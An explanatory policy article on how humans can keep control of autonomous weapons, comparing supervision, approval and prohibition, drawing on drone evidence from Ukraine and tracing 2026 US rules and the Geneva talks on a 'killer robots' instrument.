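The US targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes a future in which people monitor actions that AI initiates. It states, as quoted by NDTV, that the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Türkiye rejects constant control on legal grounds. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegation said that references to human control in the Geneva group's final report create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of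 a weapon's use.

Supervision has an advantage that is missing from both the doctrine's argument about speed and Türkiye's legal argument. A supervisor watching the whole group can see two drones heading for the same truck, or one leaving its area, while an operator busy reviewing single targets may miss both. The supervisor can check these things without judging whether the truck carries a launcher.

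Supervision is much worse at finding mistaken targets. Suppose a software update raises the share of wrong attacks from one in 100 to one in 20. A supervisor who halts the group after the third wrong attack would halt it after 60 attacks on average, assuming she can tell which attacks were wrong. From the air, a burning milk tanker may look much like a burning launcher. She could halt the group sooner by acting after the first wrong attack, but even at the normal error rate there is a 45 per cent chance that 60 attacks will include at least one wrong one, so she would often halt a group that was working as well as usual.

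The human supervisor also has only a veto, which jamming can block and a fast escalation loop can leave her no time to use. Automatic limits on the number and rate of attacks would therefore have to restrain the system when events move too fast for her to react.

### Ruling some weapons out

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews. In a statement to the Geneva group on 1 September 2026, Human Rights Watch also argued for a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

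A prohibition doesn't depend on an alert operator or a working radio, and a weapon that an army doesn't own can't interact with anyone else's. But it is hard to decide which weapons count as unpredictable. Inspectors who judge each drone alone will pass three predictable drones whose combined behaviour may be unpredictable. If they also consider everything each drone might meet, including the enemy's weapons, they will pass almost nothing. A ban on targeting people is easier to define, but it would still allow an attack on the truck, so it might not protect the farmer in his van.

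The case for prohibition is strongest when it covers a small class of weapons and the safe state is clear. The US Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed barring AI and autonomy from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee did not adopt a separate proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. A president could therefore make the final decision after seeing a machine's recommendation.

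| Failure | Approval of each attack | Approval of an area | Supervision | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A track passes to another vehicle | The drone must detect the change | The limits may still allow the attack | The supervisor may see it too late | Helps only if it covers the drone |
| One decision leads to several attacks | The approval must bind the whole group | The cap must bind the whole group | She may stop the later ones | Helps only if it covers the group |
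| A jammer cuts the link | No new attacks, but no cancellation either | Attacks continue within the limits | She loses her veto | The ban still applies |
| Two sides' weapons provoke each other | Her side answers more slowly | Her side stops at its cap | Often too slow | Works best if both sides obey |

The first three positions all depend on limits that the machines enforce, so people who disagree about where the human decision belongs could still agree on expiry times, caps for whole groups and a requirement to report merged tracks.

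### Jamming and autonomy in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence on whether a person can stay in control under jamming. Ukraine's first-person-view drones are small attack drones that a pilot steers through a camera. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of them failed to reach their targets. Jamming was one of several causes, and the failure rate varied with the place and the pilot's skill.

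One remedy is *terminal guidance*, in which the pilot chooses a target and software steers the drone over the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in March 2025 that such software raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An army that needed eight or nine drones per target would then need only one or two. The software probably does raise the success rate, but her figures don't come from a controlled comparison, and people who build or use a system have reasons to remember it working well.

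This evidence counts mainly against keeping a veto until impact, though it is often used to argue against human approval itself. With terminal guidance, the pilot still approves the target but loses the power to cancel the attack. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away and flies at 25 metres a second may be impossible to recall for 40 seconds, long enough for a family to walk up to the target. Since 2024 both armies have also kept control by flying drones that trail an optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands and the video so that radio jammers can't block them. The fibre can snag or break, and its length limits how far the drone can go.

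Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, used AI in this limited way. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could then correct their course after losing the signal, rank targets within the group and detonate on impact. So a person approved each group, though software may have decided some details of the attack.

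The evidence is weaker for claims that drones can choose and attack targets without an operator, or have already done so. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U drone, which Russia deployed in February 2025, can find, choose and attack a target without an operator. Captured wreckage could show what hardware and software a drone carried, but it can't easily show whether a person had already chosen the target. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drones had attacked on their own on a small scale, but this was a manufacturer's claim about its own product. A 2021 UN report raised the same possibility for the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, but the drone's manufacturer disputes that description.

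Reports from November 2026 disagree about whether anyone has used fully autonomous weapons. In a statement in The Straits Times, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, pointed to media reports of early use of fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The same week, the German press agency DPA reported that experts saw no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, according to IBTimes UK. Both could be right if the early cases were tests or a handful of attacks. A video of an attack looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target, so outsiders would need mission records to settle the question.

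In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Ukrainian unit had used software from a company called Swarmer more than a hundred times, usually with one scouting drone and two that carried bombs. People chose the target, and the drones determined when to strike and which would go first, much as in the truck example. Three people could run an operation that would otherwise have needed nine, but the article did not include a rate of wrong or duplicate attacks.

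### The American rules in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Stephanie Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The deadline passed in early September, but by late November no new text appeared to be public, leaving the 2023 version as the latest available.

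A Just Security article argues that the update should state how tightly an operator must define a group of targets. If a swarm hunts down tanks that have scattered and breaks the law of armed conflict, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original formation as a target would be responsible. The article also discusses "agentic warfare", a term from the company Scale AI for programs that plan and carry out several steps themselves. It is unclear where such programs fit in the current definitions.

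The targeting doctrine is already in effect, though the Pentagon approved it without announcing it and hasn't published it. It refers to completely autonomous systems in a new chapter on the future, so that reference doesn't authorise anyone to use them now. Other passages warn commanders not to rely too heavily on AI without human oversight, and hold them responsible for obeying the law of war. But according to NDTV, the doctrine calls for ethical guidelines on AI-assisted decisions without providing them.

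The doctrine suggests that AI may compare target data from several platforms to check whether they are accurate. This works only if the platforms observed the target independently, rather than all relaying one drone's uncertain identification. The same problem could affect the "interoperable network of AI agents" that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, announced in June.

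The Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, was more detailed. Each weapon would have to allow supervision, give its operators enough data to monitor it, let them intervene or end an attack, and record how it selected targets. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Both houses of Congress would have to pass the provisions before they became law.

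According to the association's summary, the draft calls for "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control", but these are a weak safeguard during jamming, when the operator can't send commands. The committee's planned repository of incidents would help more with interactions between systems, because it would include unintended behaviour and near misses as well as failures. An investigator could then find cases in which every machine had worked as specified. The draft also requires the Pentagon's operational test office to run tests in realistic conditions against adversaries that adapt, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

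Another Pentagon order could matter more for friendly systems that meet unexpectedly. On 30 September Secretary Pete Hegseth started Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) explains that a central office will coordinate spending on autonomy across the services and can influence what they test. The office could make two services test their weapons together before those weapons meet in combat. But its instructions emphasise rapid testing and fielding, and joint tests take time.

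### What the Geneva experts kept and cut

The Geneva group finished three years of drafting on 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But states including Russia and the United States insisted on cuts, and the group removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the text from international law in general to international humanitarian law.

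The loss of "design and development" matters especially for groups of machines, because a commander who uses the three drones can't make the fusion program report merged tracks if its designers never gave it that function. Traceability matters after an accident, when investigators have to follow one approval through five machines. One delegation argued, with some merit, that deleted terms such as "predictable" and "explainable" have separate technical meanings. According to another United Nations transcript, it wanted to keep them with a qualifier such as "adequately", so that a system would have to be predictable enough to inform human judgment.

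*The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, relays a *Washington Post* report that the two countries removed a requirement for a person to verify each AI-selected target before a strike. This is the most alarming report about the cuts and the hardest to confirm. The December 2025 draft does not explicitly contain such a requirement, and Human Rights Watch does not mention one in its 1 September summary of the paragraph on human control or in its list of what the final report lost.

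The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists further drafts dated 5 June, 7 July and 3 September, and one of these could have included a verification clause. The newspaper may instead have been describing a broader clause. The December draft requires a person to assess legal obligations, particularly the effects of how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Someone could do that once for a whole mission, so removing such a clause would weaken human control, but it would not remove a requirement for a person to check every target.

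| Text | What it contains about systems acting together |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Testing for unexpected emergent behaviour |
| US targeting doctrine, April 2026, as reported | Comparing target data from several platforms |
| Senate committee's draft, June 2026 | Tests against adaptive adversaries and a record of near misses |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | Treats an integrated group as one system and limits its engagements |

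None of these provisions expressly requires anyone to test or limit two friendly systems that weren't designed to work together. The Geneva draft comes closest, with a clause prohibiting the use of a weapon if its effects can't be anticipated and limited "in the circumstances of their use". Those circumstances could include a neighbour's jammer or an enemy's decoys. A government applying the rule strictly could ask its army what else would be operating nearby, but the clause doesn't require it to.

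### A mandate without a settled legal form

By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them members of the convention, according to Human Rights Watch. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in a UN General Assembly committee vote on 29 October, 163 countries supported negotiations on "an instrument", five opposed them and nine abstained. The opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The vote is strong evidence that most governments want talks, but weaker evidence that they want a binding treaty, because an instrument can be voluntary.

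The American government argues that humanitarian law already governs these weapons and prefers guidelines. Reuters reported in September that Russia, India and Türkiye supported that position, and that Washington had formally approached at least six countries to win support for its view of the draft (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Military Times, 2026). Brazil, Ireland and several African states want a binding treaty. According to Coyle, Britain, Germany and France proposed negotiations that would leave the legal form open, although NPR counted France and Germany among the countries demanding binding rules.

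British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The phrase doesn't require approval of each attack, so a British government could reduce the operator's role considerably without abandoning the policy.

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it wanted observers to speak only at the end of each session. The committee's chair had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, leading to a draft treaty protocol. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a decision that all the others support. Its members last adopted a new protocol in 2003.

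In the early hours of 21 November, countries at UN talks agreed to spend two years working on an international instrument. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. According to Anews, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one.

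Even a binding protocol would apply only to states that accept it. If the United States, Russia and Israel stayed out, their weapons could still interact with those of states that had joined.
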